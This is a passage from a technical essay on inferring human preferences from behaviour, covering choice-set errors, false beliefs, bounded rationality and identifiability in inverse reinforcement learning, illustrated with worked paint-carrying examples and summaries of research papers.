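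The recent paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* changes a different part of the model. The person doesn't know their own reward at first, but the average error in their estimate shrinks towards zero with enough experience. This would explain why a beginner carries paint too quickly, but not why a decorator with twenty years' experience still does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how far ahead people plan in each state, along with their reward. This made its imitation of people's behaviour more accurate. But the reward it inferred was consistent with the one a standard method found without limiting how far ahead people plan, so the better imitation is not evidence of a more accurate reward.

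## People who could not be more careful, or misjudged the risk

Someone who minds spills might carry a heavy tin quickly for reasons other than effort. They may be unable to carry it more steadily, like the walker with the bad knee, or they may think a full tin is stable. These people would respond differently to changes, and the learner has to correct its model differently for each.

| Why the person carries the tin quickly | Correction to the model | Would a more valuable carpet make them careful? | Would learning the real risk? |
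|---|---|---|---|
| Care is too tiring | Add the effort cost | Yes, if it is valuable enough | No |
| Care is impossible | Remove the careful option | No | No |
| They underestimate the risk | Use the risk they believe in | Yes, unless they think care is useless | Often |

### Inability as a very high cost

The Boltzmann formula divides the score of the chosen option by the sum of the scores of all options in the choice set, which contains everything the learner assumes the person could have done. The learner's assumptions about the person's abilities therefore determine which options the denominator includes.

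The person in the earlier example has a harm weight of $10 and a β of 10 per dollar, and careful carrying prevents $0.50 of expected damage. If care costs them $0.60 of effort, they are careful on 27 per cent of trips. At $1 they are careful on fewer than one trip in a hundred, and at $2 on about one in three million. At $2, deleting the careful option from the denominator makes almost no difference to the prediction. Inability is the limit of a rising cost of care, so a learner that only has to predict the person's trips can treat it as a very high cost.

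When a learner infers the harm weight, mistaking tiring care for impossible care makes it discard evidence that a spill isn't a disaster. If someone is almost never careful when care costs $1 and removes five percentage points of risk, they probably mind a spill less than losing $20. If care costs $2, they probably mind it less than losing $40. If care is impossible, their behavior puts no upper limit on how much they mind, because even someone who dreaded a spill would carry the tin the same way.

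A robot also should not take an infinite cost of care literally when it decides how to help. If a brace let the person with the bad knee carry things carefully without effort, it would save them $0.50 of expected damage per trip. The brace would be worth no more than that to them, even though they could not be careful before.

Some people can make the effort to be careful but reduce their risk only a little by doing so. Older adults kept smaller safety margins in the cup experiments because they had less control over the ball, and someone whose hands shake may walk slowly and still spill. For them, the time and effort needed to remove each percentage point of risk rises without limit, while each careful trip still takes a limited amount. A learner that modeled their difficulty only as more effort per trip would wrongly predict that they never try to be careful.

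### Spilling three-quarters of the coffee

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee. The user wants to keep the cup upright but can't coordinate the joints well enough, and spills at least 75 per cent of the coffee even on the best attempt. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement infers that the user wants to spill, because most of the alternatives spill less.

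A small calculation shows how the denominator produces this result. Suppose the robot considers only two rewards, one for spilling as much as possible and one for spilling as little as possible, and initially assigns them equal probability. Let β be 5 for a whole cup, and suppose the user spills 75 per cent.

| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Probability that the user wants to spill |
|---|---|
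| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 92% |
| 75 or 100% | 22% |
| 75% only | 50% |

Five such demonstrations would make the robot more than 99.9 per cent certain of the wrong reward if it assumed the full range of choices, and almost as certain of the right one if it used the true choice set of 75 or 100 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove four propositions about mistakes of this kind. The first three assume that the person always picks the best available option. Under that assumption, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities will be at least as confident as one that knows the true choice set, and a robot that underestimates those abilities will be no more confident than one that knows it. At worst, a robot that overestimates becomes completely confident in the wrong reward, while one that underestimates learns nothing, as in the last row of the table, where the only possible choice fits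 every reward equally well.

They call the overconfident robot "risk-seeking" and the underconfident one "risk-averse". These terms describe how quickly the robot becomes confident about the reward, not how it handles the cup. A "risk-seeking" robot might become certain that people hate spills and then carry coffee with extreme caution.

The fourth proposition explains why the robot can't rely on eventually seeing everything a person is able to do, since people trying to teach well seldom demonstrate their worst options. If a user can only tilt the cup or overturn it, and β is 5, the chance that they overturn it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

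The robot therefore has to imagine the alternatives. Jonnavittula and Losey generate them from each demonstration in three ways:

- noisier movements, which add small random deviations, as if the user's hand had slipped;
- sparser movements, which follow a similar path with less joystick input, as if the user had paid less attention;
- more constant movements, which change the joystick input less from moment to moment.

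The robot then compares the demonstration only with these alternatives and the other demonstrations. Since the generated movements tend to spill more, the demonstrated one looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. Effort partly determines which alternatives the robot generates, but it isn't part of the reward in the experiments.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on ten people, who used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint arm. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. In another, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a waste bin. Participants could control only the position of its hand. In the third, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task.

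The researchers measured how far the robot's estimated reward weights were from the true ones (error) and how much worse its learned movement was than the best one according to the true reward (regret). The new method had lower error and regret than both a standard method that assumed people could demonstrate anything and a method that used only noisier alternatives. Jonnavittula and Losey plot these differences but don't give their sizes in the text. Participants also rated the new method higher.

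All ten participants were students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, though the method is also meant for elderly and disabled users. Its settings may need tuning for each environment. More importantly for the paint carrier, the researchers built the difficulties into the controls, so inability was the right explanation. The study doesn't test what the robot would learn from people who could have done better but didn't think it was worth the effort.

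### Which mistakes about the choice set do harm

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give almost the opposite advice, which is to err towards assuming too many options. In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like paying more. The cheaper pack doesn't belong in the denominator, even though it was on the shelf.

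Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through four grids containing lava and a goal. For each class of mistake, they generated six pairs of choice sets per grid, each made up of the person's true choice set and the one the robot wrongly attributed to them. They measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Class | Robot's assumed options | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
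|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change how well the robot did. The serious harm came from class B3, where regret reached 24.7 in one case. In that class, the best option a person has can be the worst in the set the robot assumes they chose from. When they choose it, the robot learns the reverse of what they want.

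The coffee user belongs to class B2 if the robot considers every possible spill. If it leaves out the overturned cup, the case becomes B3, and the probability it gives to the user wanting a spill rises from 92 to 98 per cent. Including the overturned cup therefore helps a little, as Freedman and colleagues would predict, but removing the upright cup, which the user couldn't have managed, helps far more, as Jonnavittula and Losey would predict. The number of options matters less than whether the robot includes the bad ones the person avoided and leaves out the good ones they couldn't achieve.

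The two papers also differ on whether robots that assume too few options become overconfident. In the simulations they tended to, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that they can't. Their proof assumes that people choose perfectly, whereas the simulated robots allowed for noise, which may explain some of the difference. But the pattern in the simulations can't hold in the extreme. If the robot assumes the person had only one option, the formula gives that option a probability of 100 per cent under every reward, so the robot learns nothing from seeing the person choose it.

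### Someone who thinks a full tin is stable

Suppose a person with a harm weight of $10 wrongly believes that quick carrying spills on only 2 per cent of trips, when the real figure is 6. They are right that careful carrying spills on 1 per cent. Care costs them $0.40 and, as they see it, prevents only $0.10 of damage, so they are careful on about 5 per cent of trips. A learner that knows the effort cost but assumes they know the real risk infers a harm weight of $2. If it uses their believed reduction of one percentage point instead of the real five, it gets the right answer:

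L = ($0.40 − $0.30) / 0.01 = $10

The difficulty is finding out what people believe. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start with tasks whose rewards are known. They assume that people usually choose the actions that would be best if the world worked as those people believe it does. The learner searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely, then uses them to interpret behaviour on tasks with unknown rewards.

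The known rewards matter because, if the carpet's value is unknown, the robot can't separate how much a person thinks care reduces the risk from how much they mind the harm. Someone who thinks care removes one percentage point of risk and would value avoiding a spill at $10 behaves the same way as someone who thinks it removes five and would value avoiding a spill at $2. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between preference and behaviour from data instead of assuming it.

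Even with a known reward, one task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because any behaviour on it would make sense if the person expected every action to lead straight to success. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes restrict the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce. In a simulated grid where the user was confused about what the buttons did, a standard IRL method failed to learn the reward, but succeeded when given the user's beliefs inferred from earlier tasks. A method that tried to learn beliefs and reward together did better than chance but much worse than the one given the beliefs first.

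To detect the paint carrier's mistaken belief that full tins are stable, the robot would need to watch them carry full tins when it knew what a spill would cost them, perhaps under a series of cash penalties. Half-full tins might not reveal the mistake. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, but a person who spills on 6 per cent of trips may soon stop believing that full tins are stable. A mistaken belief about a vase that rarely breaks could last much longer.

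Reddy and colleagues tested the method with twelve people playing *Lunar Lander*, the landing game that Hong and colleagues later adapted. Each person practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with the robot's help and 45 without, according to the appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did.

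To help, the robot worked out where players expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players made successful landings significantly more often and crashed significantly less. This suggests the inferred beliefs were useful, but Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check those beliefs against what players really believed.

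A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran more slowly than it does. In their own simulations of the same game, Jonnavittula and Losey imitated human response times by limiting how often the user could change the controls. They modelled the user's difficulty as inability, whereas Reddy and colleagues modelled it as false belief. The robot's help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. That could benefit either kind of player, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

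Hong and colleagues simulated a mistake closer to the one about the tin. Their agents moved through grids where 30 per cent of moves went astray, but believed that fewer did. The more they underestimated this risk, the more they preferred a distant goal near lava to a smaller reward that was safe to reach. A learner that assumed they knew the odds could infer from their boldness that the goal was worth more. With paint, the learner is estimating the harm of a spill instead of the value of a goal, so the same overconfidence makes people seem to care too little.

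### When the person was able but tired

Now suppose a person has an old carpet and minds a spill as much as losing $2. The tin is heavy, so carrying it carefully takes effort they mind as much as losing $0.60, and it prevents only $0.10 of damage on average. They know the risks and could be careful, but they almost never are.

A robot that assumes the person cannot carry things carefully leaves careful carrying out of the options it considers. Suppose the only alternative it compares with quick carrying is a clumsier way that spills on 26 per cent of trips, and it initially treats harm weights of $2 and $20 as equally likely. After five quick trips, the probability of $20 rises only to 52 per cent, because almost anyone would avoid the clumsier way. The robot's average estimate is then about $11.40, more than five times the true $2. It might therefore recommend a spill-proof lid at $0.50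 a trip, though the lid would save this person only $0.12.

Learning nothing can therefore be harmful. A robot that included careful carrying among the person's options, with the extra effort valued at $0.60, would be 98 per cent sure of the $2 figure after seeing one quick trip, because someone with a harm weight of $20 would carry the tin carefully on 98 per cent of trips. Freedman and colleagues advise assuming many options, but the robot also has to account for effort. If it includes careful carrying but ignores the effort, it infers a harm weight of −$10 from the person's long-run behaviour.

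Inferring beliefs can also lead the robot to misread haste. Suppose it first watches the same person carry the heavy tin where a spill costs them a known $10, and they are careful on 27 per cent of trips. If the robot's model leaves out the effort of being careful, it can explain this only by supposing the person thinks care makes spills more likely, by one percentage point. When the robot then sees them hurry across the old carpet, it concludes that they are trying to protect the carpet and infers a harm weight of $50.

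Training tasks with different penalties would expose this error. With a $20 penalty, the person would usually be careful, which doesn't fit the belief that care causes spills. But the robot would still need an effort term to find the right explanation. The reward in the *Lunar Lander* study penalised crashing, speed and tilt, among other things, but not the player's effort.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try a different remedy with a robot carrying coffee. They note that people may neglect something they care about because of limited attention or physical difficulty, and that a robot can't distinguish this from indifference using demonstrations alone. Their robot looks for aspects of the task that vary widely between demonstrations, such as the cup's distance from a laptop. It says which aspect it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that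 take it into account. It then combines the two sets, giving the earlier demonstrations little weight on that aspect.

In a study with twelve people and a real arm, this improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while new demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition. Explanations also didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and people were no more likely to prefer them than to prefer watching the robot's own attempt.

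The researchers had told everyone in advance to care about all four aspects of the task, so wide variation in one of them never meant indifference. A tired paint carrier could mislead the robot even if it asked the right question. The carrier might manage three careful trips when asked about spills, and the robot would then discount the many quick trips that showed how little effort the old carpet was worth to them. If the carrier always hurried in the same way, the robot might not ask at all, because the carrier's behaviour would vary too little to look uncertain.

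## Bounded-rational models: attention, planning and habit as costs

For some people, carrying paint carefully mostly takes attention. They know the paint might spill, and they could carry it carefully without getting tired, but they carry it quickly because they are thinking about the ceiling they have to paint.

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon founded the study of bounded rationality by proposing that people settle for an option that is good enough, because searching for the best one takes time and effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue that if people had to work out how much thought a decision deserved, they would face a harder problem than the decision itself. They propose that people search until their resources run out, and that only an observer describes the result as a trade-off.

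Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, is a method for explaining behaviour. A researcher works out which way of deciding would serve people best, taking into account the time and attention it uses, and checks whether they decide that way. The closely related idea of bounded optimality, as Gershman, Lieder and colleagues define it in *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning*, adds limits on time and computing power to the usual standards of good reasoning.

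Someone who glances at the tin while walking takes their eyes off the doorway, so they should look when a glance is most likely to change what they do. Coffee mostly spills within the first few steps, so it makes sense to watch the surface then and look up afterwards. Planning a route round a vase involves a similar trade-off, because each further route takes time to consider and is less likely to improve on the best one so far. Walking at a habitual pace takes almost no thought. It usually works because the person formed the habit on ordinary trips, but it can fail when the tin is unusually full.

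All of this may be easy for a robot. If its camera can watch the paint constantly and its software can compare a thousand routes before it moves, an own-cost learner will conclude that people who look away from the tin hardly mind spills. People may also look for different information than a robot would. In six experiments with two strategy games, *Representational constraints shape human information-seeking* (2025) found that people made queries that were uninformative by an objective standard. The paper's explanation is that people simplify complicated evidence and seek information that suits their own limits. A person's glance could therefore be a form of care even if the same glance would give a robot no useful information.

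### The price of departing from habit

Ortega and Braun put the cost of thinking into a formula. A person starts with a habit, which gives each option a probability before they have thought about the decision. Thinking shifts the probabilities towards better options, and larger shifts cost more. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost depends only on the probabilities, that it adds up over successive steps, and that less probable options cost more to reach. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions. The person then chooses the probabilities that maximise

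expected utility − (1/β) × sum of P(option) × ln(P(option) / habit(option))

The solution is

P(option) ∝ habit(option) × exp(β × utility of that option)

The bounded-rational model uses utility where the Boltzmann-rational model uses reward. If the habit favours no option over another, the two models are the same.

Suppose again that quick carrying spills on 6 per cent of trips and careful carrying on 1 per cent, and that a spill has a harm weight of $10. This time care takes no physical effort, so it saves the person $0.50 a trip. Their habit is to be careful on 20 per cent of trips, and β is 2 per dollar. The odds of careful carrying are

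(0.2 / 0.8) × exp(2 × 0.50) = 0.68

so the person is careful on about 40 per cent of trips. Compared with following the habit, this prevents about 10 cents of damage a trip, and the thought it takes costs 5 to 6 cents. More thought would prevent more damage but wouldn't be worth the extra cost.

A learner that knows β but ignores the habit sees someone who is careful less than half the time, and infers that they like spills:

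L = ln(0.68) / (2 × 0.05) = −$3.9

A learner that includes the habit recovers the true figure:

L = (ln(0.68) − ln(0.2 / 0.8)) / (2 × 0.05) = $10

A model with an effort term and no habit would fit equally well. With the effort of careful carrying set at $0.69, which is ln(0.8 / 0.2) divided by β, it would also predict care on 40 per cent of trips and give a harm weight of $10. Watching the person on other carpets wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two models make the same prediction for every harm weight as long as β stays at 2.

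The mistake would matter if the robot tried to help. Someone with the habit would save about 30 cents a trip if a reminder made them careful every time. Someone for whom care really took $0.69 of effort would lose more than 11 cents a trip by following the same reminder, and needs a lighter tin instead.

### Beta as noise and beta as a resource

The Boltzmann-rational model treats a low β as noise in a person's choices. Ortega and Braun instead interpret β as the resource spent on the decision, such as time or attention. In their model, a person with a β of zero follows their habit instead of choosing at random.

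Ortega and Braun support their interpretation with a model of search in which someone draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. More draws give a better result, but each adds less than the one before, so if each draw takes time or effort, there is a best point to stop. Ortega and Braun prove that the result of a long search closely matches their formula, with β standing for the number of draws.

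In the paint example, each draw could be a way of carrying the tin that comes to mind, with a 20 per cent chance of being careful. The person collects a fixed number of ideas and then uses the best. With two ideas, they are careful on 36 per cent of trips. If each idea takes 7 cents' worth of time, a third isn't worth having, because it would prevent only 6.4 cents of damage on average. If a better carpet doubles the harm weight to $20, the person should collect five ideas, which makes them careful on 67 per cent of trips. The better carpet makes them more careful only because they think for longer. If they always stopped at two ideas, they would be careful on 36 per cent of trips over any carpet where spills mattered to them.

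If β is a resource, people should use more of it when more is at stake. The noise interpretation also predicts more care on a better carpet, but a smaller increase. In Ortega and Braun's formula with β fixed at 2, doubling the harm weight from $10 to $20 raises the share of trips on which a person carries carefully from 40 to 65 per cent. If the person also attends more closely, so that β rises to 3, the share is 83 per cent. A learner given the person's habit but still using a β of 2 would then infer a harm weight of $30, overestimating how much they mind a spill.

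*Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, 2022) uses "fixed learning" for models in which payoffs don't affect the information people gather. A person who glances at the tin equally often on every carpet fits such a model. If people pay more attention when more is at stake, they should glance at the tin more often on the good carpet.

The psychological research cited in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* only partly supports this prediction. People adjust how far ahead they plan to the demands of a task, and time pressure can make them plan less far ahead. But the prospect of a large loss can make them stop considering a course of action at all. Someone who pictures the vase breaking might reject every route near it, even if the best one passes it at a safe distance.

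### Inferring how people plan

A learner can try to infer these limits along with the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in its model of the person. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of an outcome falls quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. People who discount this way can make a plan and then abandon it.

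Suppose that being careful takes $0.40 of effort and prevents $0.50 of damage, which the person would face half a minute later. They are very impatient and give an outcome a minute away half its full weight. Ten minutes before the trip, the damage still outweighs the effort, so they plan to be careful. When the moment comes, the effort counts in full but the damage counts as only $0.33, so they hurry. A learner that accounted for the effort but not the impatience would infer that they mind a spill less than losing $8, when they actually mind it as much as losing $10.

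Evans and colleagues tested their model on stories about choosing a place to eat. In one, a person sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. The model infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that they prefer the café and gave in to temptation. In another story, the person takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen this person choose the café twice rated four explanations for these journeys. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people who had not seen the earlier choices wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three the model favoured. In a third, people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person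 preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants agreed. Because that is only 27 people, it is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the option chosen less often.

These experiments compare the model's inferences with human judgements, not with what anyone actually wanted. The model's utility can depend on the action, so it could include physical effort, but the model has no separate effort term and infers utilities only for the restaurants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a follow-up paper added short-sighted planners and planners who estimate the results of their actions from random simulations.

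Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the Boltzmann-rational model accounts for how good an action is but not how hard it is to find. They describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue one when the way to the orange one is hard to work out. Similarly, a person might carry a tray close to a vase because they missed the way round the sofa. A robot that mistook this for indifference to the risk might carry its own tray past the vase, when it could have pointed out the other route.

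In one model, each person has a budget of computation, such as the number of steps they look ahead. The learner finds the combination of budgets and rewards that best explains the recorded choices. This is practical when a reasoning method can be stopped at any point and still give an answer, because one long calculation then also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their model correctly predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, while a Boltzmann-rational model predicted 20 per cent. Their model also inferred almost perfectly how many steps ahead each agent looked. This was a best case, because the simulated agents behaved exactly as the model assumes. Even so, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes in the inferred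 rewards, which are the most important part to get right for a robot that carries paint.

With people, the gains were small or absent. Jacob and colleagues tested their model on nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player described a colour and another tried to pick it out. The speaker's budget was the number of times they reasoned about how the listener would interpret their words. When players were grouped by skill, the model identified the intended colour in 84.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann model. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7 per cent compared with 83.5 per cent. In chess, it predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.6 to 43.8 per cent for an established alternative.

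The inferred budgets were more informative. Stronger chess players seemed to compute more, and so did players who had more time or faced stronger opponents. This fits the idea that people think more when a decision calls for it, although the researchers didn't vary the stakes. None of the three tasks involved physical effort.

The 2026 work on state-dependent foresight lets the planning distance change from moment to moment. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method trains several policies that share one reward but plan different distances ahead, then estimates which mixture of them best fits each situation. On episodes not used in training, it predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard IRL method. Imitation without a reward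 did better than both, at 69 and 79 per cent.

The shared reward correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, roughly as closely as rewards from repeated runs of a single method correlate with each other. Near a vehicle, pedestrians seemed to look less far ahead and drivers seemed to look further. If people planned further ahead whenever a mistake would be worse, both groups should have looked further. But a nearby car also leaves less time to think, and the drivers' shift varied a lot between training runs. Both tasks took place on a screen, and the method has no separate term for physical effort.

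### People who are still learning

A robot may start watching a person before they have learned to carry paint well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from such a beginner under two assumptions.

One assumption is that the beginner eventually does about as well, on average, as someone who always takes the best action. An observer can then learn which action is best but not how much better it is. In the proof, a person always takes the same action, which could happen whether that action is far better than the others or all the actions are equally good. Similarly, someone who always carries the tin carefully could have any harm weight high enough to make care worthwhile.

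The other assumption is that the beginner follows the Boltzmann formula using reward estimates that improve over time. An observer who knows β can infer the reward from how often the beginner takes each action. If the beginner learns at a typical rate, quadrupling the number of trips roughly halves the observer's average error. Part of that error comes from the limited number of trips, and part from early trips when the beginner's estimates were still wrong. The guarantee is weaker if the beginner hardly ever takes one of the actions, because the observer then has little evidence about it.

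These results are theorems, and nobody has yet tested them with human data. The reward can depend on the action, so it can include effort, but the observer would infer effort and harm together. According to the paper, the Boltzmann model also doesn't capture bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know exactly how good each action was.

### Learning the bias from examples

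Each of these models assumes a particular kind of limit. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the limits from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns a reward into actions, then searched for the reward that would make the network behave as the demonstrator did.

A learner can't separate the bias from the reward using behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, or that the demonstrator chooses nearly as well as possible.

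They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in small grids, with 8,000 demonstrations per experiment. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. When the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of the tasks, the rewards it inferred for the other 1,000 led to an average of 89.5 per cent of the best possible score. The version that treated choices as near-optimal reached about 86 per cent. The same kind of network reached 80 per cent when it treated demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational and 67 per cent when it treated them as perfect.

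The version without known rewards worked only when the researchers first trained its network on simulated demonstrators that chose perfectly. Without that training, its scores were close to zero.

The networks also planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator chose perfectly, an exact planning program led to 98 per cent of the best score, and the two learning methods led to about 87 and 86 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning when choices are noisy. With noisy demonstrators, the exact program, which was designed for perfect choices, averaged about 48 per cent, while the network that was given some of the rewards averaged about 92 per cent.

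The rewards in this study depend only on where the demonstrator is, not on what they do, so they can't include the effort of carrying a tin steadily. A network trained on paint carriers would have to treat that effort as part of how people plan. That could suit a robot, which shouldn't adopt the person's reluctance to make an effort anyway. If the robot knew that a spill cost the person $10, it could learn from trips with a heavy tin that they need an extra 60 cents' worth of reason to be careful. It could then correctly infer how much they mind a spill on other carpets, as long as they carried the same tin. If they carried a lighter tin that took only 40 cents of effort, the robot would infer a harm weight of $14 instead of $10.

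### Compared with a model that only adds effort

The main advantage of a bounded-rational model over a Boltzmann-rational model with an effort term is that it can represent inattention. When β is 2, the person with the 20 per cent habit and the person with a $0.69 effort cost are both careful on 40 per cent of trips. If both have more time to think and β rises to 4, the person with the habit is careful on 65 per cent of trips. The person with the effort cost is careful on only 32 per cent, because more thought makes it clearer to them that care isn't worth the effort. No single effort cost can describe the person with the habit at both levels of attention.

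So far, this advantage has shown up more in predictions of behaviour than in inferred preferences, as in the study of foresight. Better predictions may be enough for a robot that has to decide when to remind someone about the tin, but they don't show that the robot has the right harm weight.

The extra parameters also can't all be estimated from how often a person is careful. If they are careful on 40 per cent of trips, that rate depends on their harm weight, effort, habit and β together. Even if the learner knows that β is 2 and that care takes no physical effort, the harm weight it infers depends heavily on the habit it assumes. If it assumes the person is habitually careful on 10 per cent of trips instead of the true 20, it infers a harm weight of about $18. If it assumes 30 per cent, it infers less than $5. Both are closer to the true $10 than the −$3.9 it would infer by ignoring habit,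 but all of these models fit the 40 per cent equally well.

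## Telling the cost of care apart from the dislike of damage

A person who takes 46 seconds of extra care over a carpet may mind a spill as much as losing $10 and each second of care as much as losing one cent. They would behave the same way if both figures were ten times smaller or ten times larger. Habits or mistaken beliefs about the risk could also explain their behavior. To choose among these explanations, a learner needs more assumptions, more varied data, or both.

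### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the hardest version of this problem, in which the learner has no prior information about how people turn preferences into actions. They call this process a planner. It turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

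Without further assumptions, any reward fits the observed behaviour when paired with some planner, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. More footage doesn't help, because this holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the robot then does, its losses are at least half the worst possible under some reward it can't rule out.

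Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three very short ones for any behaviour. Applied to someone carrying paint, these are:

- The person wants nothing, and carries the paint as they do regardless.
- The person wants to make exactly the movements they make.
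- The person dislikes exactly those movements, and always does what they dislike most.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any planner and reward that produce the behaviour also describe it. Most of us would say instead that the person dislikes both spills and effort. A full version of that explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. The behaviour also fits the opposite explanation, in which the person loves spills and effort but plans so perversely that they get as little as possible of either.

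Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. But even if the conjecture is wrong, the mirror image is still a problem, because it is about as short as the original in any reasonable language.

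People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will let a learner infer preferences. In the paint example, suppose the learner assumes that the person cares only about spills and effort, dislikes both, and is more likely to choose an option the better it is for them. These modest assumptions rule out the mirror image and all three short explanations, but the learner still has to find out how much the person dislikes spills and how much they dislike effort.

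One of their examples shows how it might do so. Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game after he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and think her strong hand will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. These explanations give her opposite preferences, but in practice we could tell them apart by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards.

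### Right predictions, wrong preferences

Even with sensible assumptions, a learner can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A learner that identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong may do worse, so a designer who compared the two only on their predictions would choose the wrong one. Offering the person a short cut would expose the mistake, because the first learner would predict that they would carry on with the boring task.

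A robot could make the same mistake if a person carried paint over bare concrete 99 times and over a good carpet once. If it assumed that the person never minds spills, it would correctly predict a brisk pace on every trip except the one over carpet.

Knowing how unpleasant the effort is doesn't prevent such errors. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner is given how much she dislikes the work and has to infer how much she wants it done. After six days, a learner that allows only for random noise in her choices assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started, because it now attributes the whole delay to noise. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to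 her not caring.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to what people want and concentrating on getting those right. For the paint carrier, these would include predictions about the one trip over the carpet and the decision whether to buy a spill-proof lid.

### What a second task adds

Suppose the robot watches the same person do two carrying jobs. In one, careful carrying cuts the risk of a spill by five percentage points, and the person is careful on 73 per cent of trips. In the other, it cuts the risk by ten points, and they are careful on 99.8 per cent. The log-odds of careful carrying (the logarithm of the number of careful trips for each quick one) are 1 and 6. In a Boltzmann-rational model with an effort term, this means that

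β × (0.05 L − c) = 1

β × (0.10 L − c) = 6

where L is the harm weight and c the cost of taking care on one trip. Subtracting one equation from the other gives βL = 100, and putting this back into either gives βc = 4. So

c / L = 4 / 100 = 0.04

The unknown β has cancelled out. This person finds care worthwhile whenever it removes more than four percentage points of risk. From the first job alone, the learner could have inferred only that the ratio was below 0.05.

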